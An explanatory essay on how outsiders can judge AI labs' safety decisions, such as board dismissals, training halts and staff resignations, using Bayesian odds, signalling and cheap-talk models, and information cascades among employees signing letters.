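# How Outsiders Judge AI Labs' Safety Decisions from What Insiders Do

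## What outsiders see when a lab's leaders act on safety grounds

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are the companies that train the most capable AI models. Their boards or executives sometimes take drastic steps, such as dismissing a colleague, halting a training run or holding back a finished model, that they or others defend as reducing danger from AI. The evidence behind these decisions usually stays inside the company, often because it consists of private messages or of test results that would help an attacker. People without access to it draw conclusions from what the lab's staff, directors and investors do next.

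The most famous case began on 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI (2023) explained the decision publicly in one sentence, saying that the board had concluded after a review that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered its work. Within three days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit, and Altman was back within the week. Few of the signers can have known much more about the board's reasons than newspaper readers did, but their near-unanimity looked to outsiders like the judgment of well-informed people.

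### Insiders who know and insiders who don't

A safety-motivated governance action is a decision by a lab's board or executives that someone defends, or that the public widely understands, as reducing danger from AI. The definition doesn't depend on the real motive, which people often dispute. For example, many observers took Altman's dismissal for a safety decision, but WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed it for OpenAI, concluded that concerns about product safety or security had not been behind it, according to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024.

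An insider is anyone who works for, governs or advises the lab. An informed insider has also seen the evidence behind the particular decision. An outsider is anyone who must judge the decision without that evidence, including investors, the public and usually most of the lab's own employees. An engineer who learns of a dismissal from a company-wide message is an outsider when judging the board's reasons, despite knowing the office, the gossip and how the chief executive behaves in meetings.

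Which people are informed depends on the decision. When a board removes a chief executive, they may be the directors and a few executives who brought complaints. When a lab slows work on a model because it may be too good at hacking, they include the people who ran the tests, who can be fairly junior. OpenAI slowed work on a model called Astra in August 2026 after concluding that it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities", according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) listed what the company had paused and why. The public got far more explanation than in 2023, though ordinary readers still could not rerun tests on an unreleased model.

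Some actions leave no public trace for months. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's non-profit board, testified at a trial in 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model, and that the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, notes that the public still lacks details of when and why. Because there was no dispute, outsiders had no letter or walkout to interpret. They therefore see a skewed sample of cases, with too many decisions that leaders announced or that caused a fight.

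### Who holds power in a lab

In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. The chief executive runs the business, which at an AI lab includes deciding which models to train and release. Outside investors put up the money and expect a return. OpenAI and Anthropic have each added a body whose members are supposed to have no financial stake in the company's success.

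In 2023, OpenAI's board governed a non-profit that controlled the whole company. Most of the board's members were independent and held no equity in OpenAI, so they had no shares to lose by removing Sam Altman, a successful chief executive, unlike many of the people who worked for him.

In October 2025 the non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (a company with a legal duty to pursue a stated mission as well as profit). OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the holdings at that date as 26% for the Foundation, roughly 27% for Microsoft, and 47% for current and former employees and investors. The Foundation appoints every director of the Group and can replace them at any time. Not For Private Gain reports that, under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the Group's directors may consider only the mission,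 not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security.

This check is weaker in practice than on paper because the two boards consist almost entirely of the same people. Kolter was the only exception when Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* called the boards "virtually identical" and described the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman. The OpenAI Foundation has since announced the appointment of Paul Christiano, who has worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to its board and safety committee. He will be a non-voting observer at the Group. Because the boards overlap so much, approval by both gives an outsider little more evidence than approval by one.

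Anthropic's version is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. When the economist Ben Bernanke became a trustee, Anthropic said that the trustees hold no equity, are paid only for their time and can appoint members of the company's board. The founders and staff still have a good deal of power. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it created five classes of common stock and offered only one for sale, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special share, and that founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If that is right, employees can help undo a safety decision, so their opinion of it can affect whether it stands, as well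 as being evidence of its merits.

Labs pay their staff partly in shares or rights to shares. While a company is private, staff cannot sell these on an exchange, so they wait for a tender offer, an organised sale in which investors buy employees' shares. The price depends on what investors think of the company at the time. A decision that frightens investors therefore reduces the wealth of the employees whom outsiders look to in judging whether it was sound.

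### Three tests of legitimacy

Critics of a decision like the one in 2023 tend to call it illegitimate, a word that covers several different complaints. Organisation scholars usually start from the definition in *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995), a "generalized perception or assumption" that an entity's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms, values and beliefs of some social system. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a review that Suchman co-wrote, recommends dropping "desirable" because it invites confusion with status and reputation, and defines legitimacy as perceived appropriateness. It also distinguishes between organisations that people take for granted, those that people have examined and accepted, and those under active dispute. Most of the time, hardly anyone outside a lab thinks about its board. A sudden dismissal puts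 the board in dispute, and people who have never read its bylaws have to form a view.

Both definitions are about perception. A decision can look proper to nearly everyone and rest on a mistake, or look outrageous and be correct. What an outsider wants to know about a single decision is whether the leaders made it rightly, and that comes down to three tests:

- Authority: who may decide. Did these people have the power to do this under the law and the company's own rules?
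- Procedure: how they decided. Did they investigate, hear the other side, and tell those who needed to know?
- Grounds: whether the facts justified it. Was the executive in fact deceptive, or the model in fact dangerous?

The WilmerHale review of the 2023 dismissal reached different conclusions about the old board's authority, procedure and grounds. According to OpenAI's summary, the board had acted within its "broad discretion". Its procedure was poor because it acted on a shortened timetable, without notifying key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. On grounds, the reviewers found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". A board with broad discretion may dismiss a chief executive whose conduct does not require dismissal, so the finding leaves open whether the decision was reasonable. A committee of the successor board issued the summary,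 and that board had an interest in the review's conclusions.

The same separation applies to what insiders do. If a hundred employees sign a letter complaining that they learned of a dismissal from the news, that is good evidence of poor procedure but almost none about the grounds, because leaders may also act in haste when they have excellent reasons, perhaps especially then. A researcher who resigns and describes alarming test results gives outsiders some evidence about the grounds, but none about whether the board had the power to act. An employee may also sincerely call a decision illegitimate because it hurts them. Suchman calls approval or disapproval based on the audience's own interests pragmatic legitimacy, and distinguishes it from moral approval.

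Outsiders can often tell whether a lab's leaders had the authority to act without looking at how insiders behave, because a lawyer can read the bylaws and court rulings. Whether the leaders followed proper procedure is harder to tell, but a timeline usually becomes public. The evidence for their safety grounds stays private, so people use who signs and who leaves mostly to judge those grounds.

*Microlevel Judgments of Organizational Legitimacy* (Thaler, Sievert and colleagues, 2026) reports two survey experiments on how people judge an organisation's legitimacy. The experiments involved 1,866 people in Germany, and one was about a public participation process, the other about a COVID-19 testing and vaccination centre. The paper distinguishes between authorization, which is support from superiors, governments or experts, and endorsement, which is support from peers and subordinates. Endorsement,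 high or low, shaped people's judgements more than authorization did, contrary to what earlier theory had suggested. When the two conflicted, criticism from authorities outweighed high endorsement, but approval from authorities made no discernible difference when endorsement was low. The strongest predictor was whether the organisation was of the type, public or private, that people expected to be doing the job.

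The result from the vaccination centre may not apply to an AI lab, which is a very different setting. If it does, a letter from the staff will sway the public more than any reminder that the board acted within its rights. The public's reaction will also depend partly on whether people already thought a part-time non-profit board was suited to running a technology company.

### The choices outsiders can see

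The following kinds of visible choices come up most often around labs, and each has everyday explanations unrelated to the evidence.

- Signing a letter. Outsiders can count signatures, which is much of their appeal. But somebody else wrote the text, a signer may care about only one line of it, and a threat to resign is not a resignation. Outsiders also seldom learn who read the letter and declined.
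- Resigning. This normally costs the person a salary and sometimes shares, so it looks weightier than a signature. It costs a good deal less if a rival has already made an offer.
- Staying. Most insiders stay after most decisions. They may agree with the decision, or be waiting for their shares, or think they can do more good from within.
- Speaking in public. Speech has content, and a speaker can state which of the three tests they think the leaders failed. The speaker may also still depend on the company, or be competing with it.
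- Staying silent. An insider may keep quiet out of agreement, ignorance, fear or a duty of confidentiality, and all four look the same from outside.
- Buying or selling shares. Here people back an opinion with money, but the opinion is about the price. An investor who thinks a pause in training fully justified might sell because of it, since a pause delays revenue.

### From a choice to a change of belief

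Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how far any of these choices should move an outsider. It is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 1:4 on a claim mean one chance that it is true for every four that it is false, which is a probability of one in five, or 20%. The likelihood ratio of an observation is how many times more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule is then a single multiplication:

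posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are those the outsider held before the observation, and the posterior odds are those they should hold after it.

Suppose a lab's leaders halt a training run, and an outsider puts the odds that they had good grounds at 1:4. A member of the safety team then publicly defends the halt. If such a defence follows 30% of well-grounded halts and 10% of groundless ones, the likelihood ratio is 3 and the posterior odds are 3:4, a probability of 3/7, or about 43%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 100 such halts, 20 would be well grounded, and 6 of those would be defended. Of the 80 groundless halts, 8 would be defended. So 6 of the 14 defended halts would be well grounded.

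The outsider's confidence that the halt was justified has more than doubled, but they should still think it was probably groundless. Another outsider who began at 4:1 in favour would move to 12:1, or about 92%. Both have learned the same amount from the same act and still disagree widely, which is one reason public arguments over these episodes seldom end when someone new backs one side.

An act with a likelihood ratio of 1 is not evidence for or against a claim, however dramatic the act is, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against the claim. The same act can have different ratios for different claims. The safety researcher's defence might have a ratio of 3 for the claim about the grounds for the halt and almost exactly 1 for the claim about who had authority to order it.

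The 30% and the 10% in the example are invented. Nobody has good figures for real labs, because there have been too few such decisions to estimate them from. People are most likely to forget the 10%. They naturally ask whether a researcher would defend a well-grounded halt, but are much less likely to ask how often the same researcher would have defended a groundless one out of loyalty to colleagues or a general liking for caution.

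## How much a single insider's choice reveals

To estimate the likelihood ratio of a resignation, an outsider needs some idea of how insiders decide whether to resign. Suppose an engineer puts a probability r on the lab's current work being seriously dangerous. If it is, leaving is worth B to the engineer, who stops contributing to the harm and becomes freer to warn people. Leaving costs C whether or not the danger is real. C includes salary, unsold shares, friendships at work and any influence over what the lab does next. The engineer leaves when

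r × B > C, which is the same as r > C/B.

Whether a lab was right to halt or continue its work depends on whether the danger is real, so outsiders would like to know r, the probability that it is. They can't see r, but a resignation gives them a lower bound if they can estimate C, what the employee loses by leaving, and B, what the employee would pay to be out of a dangerous lab. An engineer with a B of $5 million and a C of $1 million leaves once r passes 20%. If C is $4 million, the same engineer stays until r passes 80%. B matters as much as C. A very conscientious employee has a high B and may leave over a small risk, so a resignation by a less scrupulous colleague who stands to lose the same amount is more alarming.

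An engineer who stays has revealed only that r is no higher than C/B. If C/B is 80%, that engineer may see no danger at all or may think danger more likely than not. If C is larger than B, even an engineer who is certain of the danger stays. Loyalty adds to C. Patrick Bergemann of the University of California, Irvine, argues that people in close-knit groups are less likely to blow the whistle on a fellow member. AI research teams are often close-knit.

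Some invented figures show how much more an insider's departure can reveal than a decision to stay. Suppose 12% of informed insiders would leave a dangerous lab within a year, and 2% would leave a safe one. One departure then has a likelihood ratio of 6 in favor of the lab being dangerous, while one decision to stay has a ratio of 88/98, or about 0.9. An outsider who initially thought there was a 20% chance that the lab was dangerous would raise that to 60% after learning that an insider had left, but lower it only to 18% after learning that the insider had stayed.

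### What the insider had seen

The rule gives a bound on what the insider believes, which may have little to do with what is true. Insiders have opinions about AI before they join a lab, and some arrive already close to the point of leaving. The strength of the evidence that would push them over it is easy to work out with odds. A threshold of 80% is odds of 4:1, and an insider who updates by Bayes' rule reaches it after evidence with a likelihood ratio of

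threshold odds ÷ prior odds.

Three engineers could write the same resignation letter after seeing evidence of very different strength. Suppose each resigns once they put the odds of danger above 4:1. One who joined thinking danger unlikely, at odds of 1:9, must have seen evidence with a combined likelihood ratio above 36. One who joined at even odds needed only 4, and one who joined at 3:1 needed about 1.3, which a bad week and a few worrying articles might supply.

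Outsiders learn the most from the first engineer to leave, provided that engineer acted on evidence from inside the lab. If an employee without inside information resigns after reading the news, that adds little to what a careful reader already knew.

The people who know most about a model tend to be the ones who built it, so they often have an interest in the outcome. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, model a leader who can consult a less-informed adviser with similar aims, a better-informed one with a stronger bias, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may at first drop the like-minded adviser to keep the informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader replaces the informed adviser with the like-minded one. Outsiders face a similar choice between an executive who has read every test result but owns a large amount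 of company stock and an independent academic who has read only the public summary.

### What leaving costs

The amount of money a person gave up by resigning is not enough to show how much the resignation reveals. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) shows why. In its main example, workers in one group produce 1 each and workers in another produce 2. An employer who cannot tell them apart pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain level of education, y*, and 1 to everyone else. Reaching that level costs the less productive workers y* and the more productive ones half as much. Since qualifying raises anyone's pay by 1, the less productive workers don't qualify if y* is above 1, and the more productive ones do if y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups completely, although education makes nobody more productive in the example. If education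 cost both groups the same, they would all make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

An engineer who resigns and forfeits $2 million in shares loses the same amount whether or not they believe the lab is dangerous. Economists call such an expense "burned money". Kartik's *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* contrasts it with Spence's signals because its cost does not vary with what the sender knows. But Spence counted psychic costs along with financial ones, and staying is more unpleasant for an engineer who believes the work is dangerous. If a worried engineer would give up $1.5 million to be rid of that feeling, leaving has a net cost of $0.5 million for them and $2 million for an unworried engineer.

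Now suppose a public resignation brings attention, esteem and job offers worth $1 million. The worried engineer leaves and the unworried one stays, so outsiders can tell them apart. Both would leave if the rewards were worth $3 million, and neither would if they were worth $200,000. The resignation is informative only when the reward falls between what leaving would cost the worried engineer and what it would cost the unworried one. Encouraging more insiders to speak up therefore involves a trade-off. If a donor promised to replace the forfeited shares, worried people could leave more easily, but outsiders would learn less from each departure.

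Outsiders also can't rely much on the reputation of an employee who resigns. Spence assumed that job applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling. Most people resign from a frontier lab once, if ever, so they have no record of earlier warnings for outsiders to check.

### What a speaker wants

Most of what insiders do in public is talk, and they often give up nothing by talking. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender who can say anything to a receiver without penalty, and the receiver's response then affects them both. If the two want different responses, the sender can at best credibly indicate which of several broad ranges the truth lies in. The receiver can learn more when their interests are closer.

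The head of a safety team may have privately measured a model's danger on a scale from 0 to 1 and want the public to react as though it were 0.1 higher. If people believed every figure, the safety head would report 0.5 after finding 0.4. People would learn to subtract, the safety head would exaggerate further, and exact figures would become meaningless. Vague statements can still be credible. Wolitzky's MIT lecture *Cheap Talk* (2024) works through the standard case, where every level is equally likely and each side's loss grows with the square of the error. Each credible range is then wider than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.1, so only two ranges fit, from 0 to 0.3 and from 0.3 to 1. The safety head can therefore credibly say "low" or "not low". "Low" narrows the possibilities much more, because it goes against what the safety head would like people to think. With a bias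 of 0.25 or more, nothing the safety head says carries information.

Outsiders learn nothing from a statement that requires no sacrifice if the speaker wants the same reaction whatever the truth is. Many farewell messages come close to this. Departing employees usually want to stay on good terms with former colleagues and may still own shares, so they have reason to praise a lab whether it is safe or dangerous. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Ilya Sutskever has officially left OpenAI* made roughly this point when Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left in 2024 and expressed confidence in the company's future safety.

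A speaker's bias is less of a problem when what they say goes against it. The political scientist Randall Calvert argued in 1985 that a rational decision maker may do well to seek out biased advice, even when neutral advice is no harder to get. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applied this to foreign policy. If an adviser opposes a kind of proposal they normally favour, the leader gets a warning that a neutral adviser could not have given.

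Letterie and Swank (1997) model a version of this idea in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*. An adviser knows a project's quality and recommends it if that quality plus the adviser's own leaning is above zero. Suppose the project is the release of a new AI model, and its quality is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 10. A neutral adviser says yes whenever quality is positive, so a yes implies an average quality of 5 and a no implies −5. A safety researcher who strongly dislikes releases might have a leaning of −8. They say yes only if quality is above 8, so their yes implies an average of 9. Their no covers everything from −10 to 8 and implies an average of −1, barely below the starting average of zero. An outsider should therefore take approval from a long-standing opponent of releases very seriously, but that person's objection reveals little because it was largely expected.

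The researcher says yes only one time in ten, so most of their advice is nearly worthless. In Letterie and Swank's model, a policy maker learns most from an adviser whose leaning matches their own. The model also assumes that everyone knows the adviser's leaning, but outsiders often have to guess it, and a wrong guess can change what they conclude. Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce (2013), in *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters*, consider rational voters whose good opinion of a candidate strengthens after they hear something negative. At a lab, this could happen if a former employee with wide access and an obvious grudge produced only a trivial complaint. A listener might reasonably infer there was nothing worse to find.

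### Leaders who act out of character

A similar argument applies to the leaders' own decisions. US President Richard Nixon, a fierce anti-communist, opened relations with communist China, and many people have said that only someone like him could have done it. Cukierman and Tommasi (1998) offer an explanation in *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?* Voters know less than politicians about which policies will work, and they are also unsure about the politicians' ideology. When a dove proposes peace talks, voters can't tell whether the circumstances call for them or the dove simply likes peace talks. A hawk is unlikely to propose them for ideological reasons. Under some conditions, a party's electoral prospects improve the more out of character its proposal is, and support for a policy depends on the combination of the policy and the politician proposing it.

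The equivalent at a lab is a chief executive who is known for releasing models quickly but halts one. Suppose such a person would halt 20% of dangerous models and 1% of harmless ones, while a cautious chief executive would halt 90% and 40%. A halt has a likelihood ratio of 20 if the first orders it and 2.25 if the second does. If outsiders consider the two types equally likely, the ratio is 55/20.5, or about 2.7. Most of the advantage disappears because cautious leaders order most of the halts. A leader's reputation for haste therefore helps outsiders only if they are fairly sure it is deserved.

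*Why Only Nixon Could Go to China* (Cowen and Sutter, 1998) distinguishes between issues that depend on information, where everyone might agree if they knew the facts, and issues that depend on values, where they never will. In its model, politicians know which kind of issue they face, but voters don't. Similarly, when an executive who favors moving fast calls a halt, it suggests that the issue was one of information. But outsiders should check that the halt went against the executive's interests. A company short of computing power may have to delay a model anyway, and publicly claiming that a product is too powerful to release can be good advertising.

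Such decisions should also be rare. An earlier version of the Nixon paper, by Cukierman and Tommasi (1997), finds that reversals tend to follow extreme and unlikely circumstances. An executive who halts a model every few months is probably not as reckless as outsiders think.

### Counting resignations

News reports usually describe one resignation at a time, and readers tend to interpret each one by itself. Hearing that at least one person resigned is surprisingly different from hearing that exactly one did.

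Suppose that some safety staff resign and cite danger in the year after a disputed decision, and that their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of events that happen independently at a steady rate. The mean is 3 if the lab is dangerous and 1 if it is not. With a mean of m, the probability of exactly k resignations is

e^(−m) × m^k / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (with 0! equal to 1). Dividing the formula for m = 3 by the formula for m = 1 cancels k! and leaves

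likelihood ratio = e^(−2) × 3^k, or about 0.135 × 3^k.

Each further resignation triples the ratio, but it starts low because a dangerous lab would very probably have lost somebody. The probability of at least one resignation is 1 − e^(−3), or 95%, at a dangerous lab and 1 − e^(−1), or 63%, at one that isn't. The last column of the table gives the new belief of an outsider who began at 20%.

| Resignations in the year | Probability if dangerous | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | New belief in danger |
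|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 36.8% | 0.14 | 3% |
| Exactly 1 | 14.9% | 36.8% | 0.41 | 9% |
| Exactly 2 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 1.2 | 23% |
| Exactly 3 | 22.4% | 6.1% | 3.7 | 48% |
| Exactly 4 | 16.8% | 1.5% | 11 | 73% |
| At least 1 | 95.0% | 63.2% | 1.5 | 27% |

An outsider who hears only that someone has resigned should become slightly more worried. If they then learn that nobody else resigned all year, they should be less worried than before they heard about the resignation, however eloquent the resignation letter was. Three resignations in a year are fairly strong evidence of danger.

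The timing of resignations explains the apparent paradox. Suppose the one resignation comes in the first month, when the expected numbers are 3/12 and 1/12. Exactly one resignation in that month has a ratio of about 2.5, so at that point it is evidence of danger. Eleven months without another have a ratio of about 0.16, and multiplying the two gives 0.41 again. A long period in which nobody on the team leaves can therefore reveal a good deal, even though one person's decision to stay reveals little.

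The calculation needs a complete count. If some worried staff leave quietly, or sign agreements that stop them from explaining why, an outsider who has heard of one resignation knows only that there was at least one. The outsider should also decide which departures count before looking for them, because people leave a company with thousands of employees every week, and it is easy to find three with something critical to say. The Poisson formula also assumes that people leave independently, which is not true if one resignation prompts the next.

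The small ratio for "at least one" fits a more general argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Against Learning From Dramatic Events* that someone who already expects a kind of event to happen now and then should change their mind only a little when it does. The essay's example is the possibility that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. Similarly, anyone who expected a few safety researchers to resign from any large lab should change their mind only a little when the first one resigns.

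### Other reasons for leaving

People also leave labs for reasons unrelated to danger, which adds departures at safe and dangerous labs alike. Suppose that fear of danger would drive out 10% of a dangerous lab's safety staff in a year and 1% of a safe lab's, a ratio of 10. If another 8% leave either way, the figures become 18% and 9%, and the ratio falls to 2. Stated reasons only partly help to identify who left over danger, since someone who left over a missed promotion may cite danger because it is more flattering.

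Outsiders most often suspect that an insider acted out of a personal grievance. A grievance weakens the evidence if the quarrel would have happened at any lab, but some grievances result from how the lab treats safety. If a team leader quits in anger because the company took away the computers promised for safety tests, the resignation is still evidence of how the company treats safety, and an outsider who dismisses the leader as bitter ignores that evidence.

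A better job offer lowers C. If a rival matches the engineer's pay and replaces the lost shares, C may fall to almost nothing, and then the engineer leaves at almost any r. Leaving to build such systems at another company is inconsistent with saying that no company can build them safely, but consistent with saying only that the old employer was worse than its competitors.

Prior ideology reduces how much new evidence even a sincere insider needs, as with the engineer who joined at odds of 3:1. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about human extinction, Interconnects, the newsletter of the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, defended Coxon's good faith and added that a substantial group of frontier lab employees hold similar views. If so, many people with a similar r stayed, and Coxon may have differed from them in having a lower C or a higher B. Lambert also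 thinks that many lab employees are out of touch in ways that affect their forecasts, which would make r itself less reliable. A change of mind is better evidence than a settled conviction. If somebody joined with strong worries, stayed for four years and left the week after a particular test, outsiders at least know which date to ask about.

When insiders repeat public facts, outsiders can end up counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a lab publishes a worrying test result with a likelihood ratio of 3, and an outsider moves from odds of 1:4 to 3:4, or 43%. A week later an employee resigns and cites that result. If the outsider multiplies by 3 again, they reach 9:4, or 69%, despite learning nothing new about the model. The resignation may still have a ratio a little above 1, because someone who understands the test thought the result serious enough to quit over. But if the employee had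 seen only the published version, the outsider should stay close to 43%.

### Working with guessed numbers

All the rates in these examples are guesses, and a sceptic may say that the arithmetic only makes a prejudice look scientific. If a safe lab would average two resignations a year instead of one, the ratio for exactly three resignations drops from 3.7 to about 1.2. A critic of the lab could assume a rate of one and its press office a rate of two, and neither could prove the other wrong.

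Outsiders have to guess less than it seems, because only the ratio between the likelihoods matters. Arbital's *High-speed intro to Bayes's rule*, an online tutorial, points out that likelihoods of 90% and 30% lead to the same answer as 45% and 15%. An outsider can have a view on how much more often worried engineers resign at dangerous labs than at safe ones without knowing how often they resign at either.

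The order of the ratios is also easier to defend than their size. In the Poisson example, four resignations are stronger evidence than three for any pair of means, as long as dangerous labs lose more people than safe ones. The same goes for comparisons between individuals. Imagine three people who resign after a lab releases a disputed model:

- an evaluator who ran the tests, used to defend the company in public, has no new job and describes results that nobody had published
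- a colleague from the same team who moves to a rival on the same pay
- a recruiter who has worried about AI for years, gives up a large block of shares and cites a newspaper article.

The evaluator's resignation should have the highest ratio on any reasonable figures, because the colleague gave up less than the evaluator and the recruiter knew less. The order of the other two is debatable, because the colleague had better access but the recruiter gave up more.

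A ranking can't show whether the evaluator's ratio is 2 or 20, but outsiders can work out how large it must be to support the conclusion they are being asked to accept. Someone who starts at odds of 1:4 that a lab is dangerous needs a ratio above 4 before danger becomes more likely than not. They can then ask whether resignations like the evaluator's are more than four times as common at dangerous labs as at safe ones. People will answer differently depending on what they think the evaluator had access to, what the evaluator gave up by resigning, and why the evaluator left. There is often some evidence on these points.

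## How choices made in sequence stop carrying information

Staff at a lab can see what colleagues have already done and reasonably treat it as evidence, so their decisions rarely have the independence that the Poisson formula assumes. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that relying on others' choices in this way can go badly wrong even when everyone is rational and wants only to be right.

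In Banerjee's opening example, 100 people choose in turn between restaurants A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the person with the one tip for A goes first and chooses A. The second diner infers the first one's tip, sees that it cancels their own, relies on the 51% chance and chooses A. Since the second diner would have chosen A with either tip, the third learns nothing from that choice and is in the same position as the second. All 100 people eat at A, although the tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better. If the second diner had followed their own tip, the third would have known of two tips for B and one for A, and everyone after the second diner would have chosen B.

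### A letter signed one name at a time

The model in Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's paper is easy to apply to a lab. Suppose the leaders have halted a training run, and some employees are circulating a letter demanding that it resume. Staff initially think the halt is equally likely to be groundless or well grounded. Each employee has a private signal, perhaps an impression from working with the model, which is right with probability p = 0.7. One signal therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. Employees decide one after another, and they see who has already signed or declined but not anyone else's signal. They care only about being right, so they sign if they think the halt is probably groundless. This assumption leaves out anyone who signs for gain or safety. An employee who is exactly undecided follows their own signal.

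The first employee signs if their signal is against the halt, so the second can work out that signal from the choice. If the first signs, the second also signs when their own signal is against the halt. When it supports the halt, the two signals cancel, and the second follows their own and declines. The first two choices therefore reveal both employees' signals.

If both have signed, a third employee whose signal supports the halt has one signal for it and two against. That makes the halt 70% likely to be groundless, so the third employee signs, as they would have with the opposite signal. This is an information cascade. The fourth employee sees three signatures but knows that the third would have signed anyway. The fourth therefore has no more information than the third had and also signs regardless of their own signal, as does every later employee, including the seven-hundredth.

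If the first two disagree, their signals cancel and the third employee is in the same position as the first. Only the lead matters, meaning the number who have signed minus the number who have declined.

| Lead so far | Employee with a signal against the halt | Employee with a signal for the halt |
|---|---|---|
| +2 or more | signs | signs |
| +1 | signs | undecided, so declines |
| 0 | signs | declines |
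| −1 | undecided, so signs | declines |
| −2 or less | declines | declines |

The first two signals are both right with probability p², or 49%, and both wrong with probability (1 − p)², or 9%. In the remaining 42% of cases they differ and the process starts again. The probability that a cascade is right is therefore

p² / (p² + (1 − p)²) = 0.49/0.58, or about 84%,

and it is wrong about 16% of the time. Cascades also start quickly. The chance that ten people decide without starting one is 0.42 to the fifth power, or about 1.3%.

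Each employee does better by following the others, since they are then right 84% of the time rather than 70%. That is still a poor result for a large workforce, because it makes a cascade of 700 signatures only about as reliable as a majority vote among five colleagues who have not conferred. In a wrong cascade, about 70% of the followers have private signals against what they are doing. The result also depends heavily on the order in which employees choose. If the first two have signals against the halt and the next eight have signals for it, all ten sign, but none of them would sign if the order were reversed.

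An outsider should treat the whole run as two signals, with a likelihood ratio of (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4, however many people follow. Ten agreeing independent signals would have a ratio of (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or about 4,800. Someone who started with odds of 1:4 that the halt was groundless would raise the probability to 58% after a ten-signature cascade, but to 99.9% after ten independent signatures.

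The 84% depends on what undecided people do. Bikhchandani and his co-authors assume they toss a coin, which lowers the figure to about 75%, because the second signature may be the result of the toss. Wu, Poojary and Berry (2025) assume undecided people follow their own signals and get 84% in *Observational Learning with a Budget*. But they find that the figure falls to about 75% if the signals are even slightly more reliable in one state than in the other. A contrary signal then no longer fully cancels the first choice, so one early choice in the favoured direction is enough to start a cascade.

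A slightly better-informed first mover has a similar effect. If the first employee's signal is right 75% of the time and everyone else's 70%, the second employee defers to the first, and the cascade is right only 75% of the time. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of the field by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), mentions an old remedy. Judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from most junior to most senior, so the juniors could not simply follow their elders. When a lab's most admired scientist signs a letter first, junior colleagues can simply follow.

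### How a cascade breaks

People in a cascade know that it rests on very little evidence. If the lab publishes a test result that supports the halt and is exactly as informative as one employee's signal, it effectively cuts the lead from two to one, and the next employee follows their own signal again. Under the coin-toss rule, an even weaker disclosure is enough. A result with a likelihood ratio above about 13 in favour of the halt would make every later employee decline, whatever their own signal was and whether ten people had signed by then or 700. If ten people had signed independently, the same result would only reduce their combined likelihood ratio from 4,800 to about 370.

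A small amount of news can therefore reverse a large majority. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a village in New Mexico where the share of growers planting a new hybrid corn went from none in 1945 to 60% in 1947. The hybrid yielded three times as much as the old seed, but two years later the share was down to 3% because the villagers had decided it tasted worse.

A better-informed person who goes against the others can have the same effect. Suppose an evaluator whose evidence is right 90% of the time, a ratio of 9, is asked to sign after a cascade has begun. If the evaluator's evidence supports the halt, it outweighs the cascade's ratio of 5.4, and the evaluator declines. Colleagues who know how good that evidence is now have odds of about 1.7:1 in favour of the halt, which is weak enough for them to use their own signals again. If the evaluator signs instead, the combined ratio against the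 halt rises to 49. A late signature can therefore be informative if the signer would have refused had their evidence pointed the other way. But colleagues have to know about the evidence. In the 1992 model, people treat a refusal by someone with no special information as a mistake and keep signing.

Other kinds of conformity are harder to disrupt than cascades. When people join because they would be punished for staying out, or because joining benefits them more as more people do it, a larger group is harder to break up. Outsiders can therefore use a strong and credible disclosure as a rough test. If it changes nobody's behaviour, the signers probably had either much better evidence than the cascade model assumes or reasons for signing other than evidence.

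Once a cascade is under way, any honest disclosure helps, because the followers' choices were adding no information. But disclosure before the first choice can do harm. If the leaders put out a vague statement that is right 71% of the time, everyone whose own signal is right 70% of the time will follow it, and the group will be right 71% of the time instead of 84%. An early statement should therefore contain a good deal of evidence.

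### Rare but overwhelming evidence

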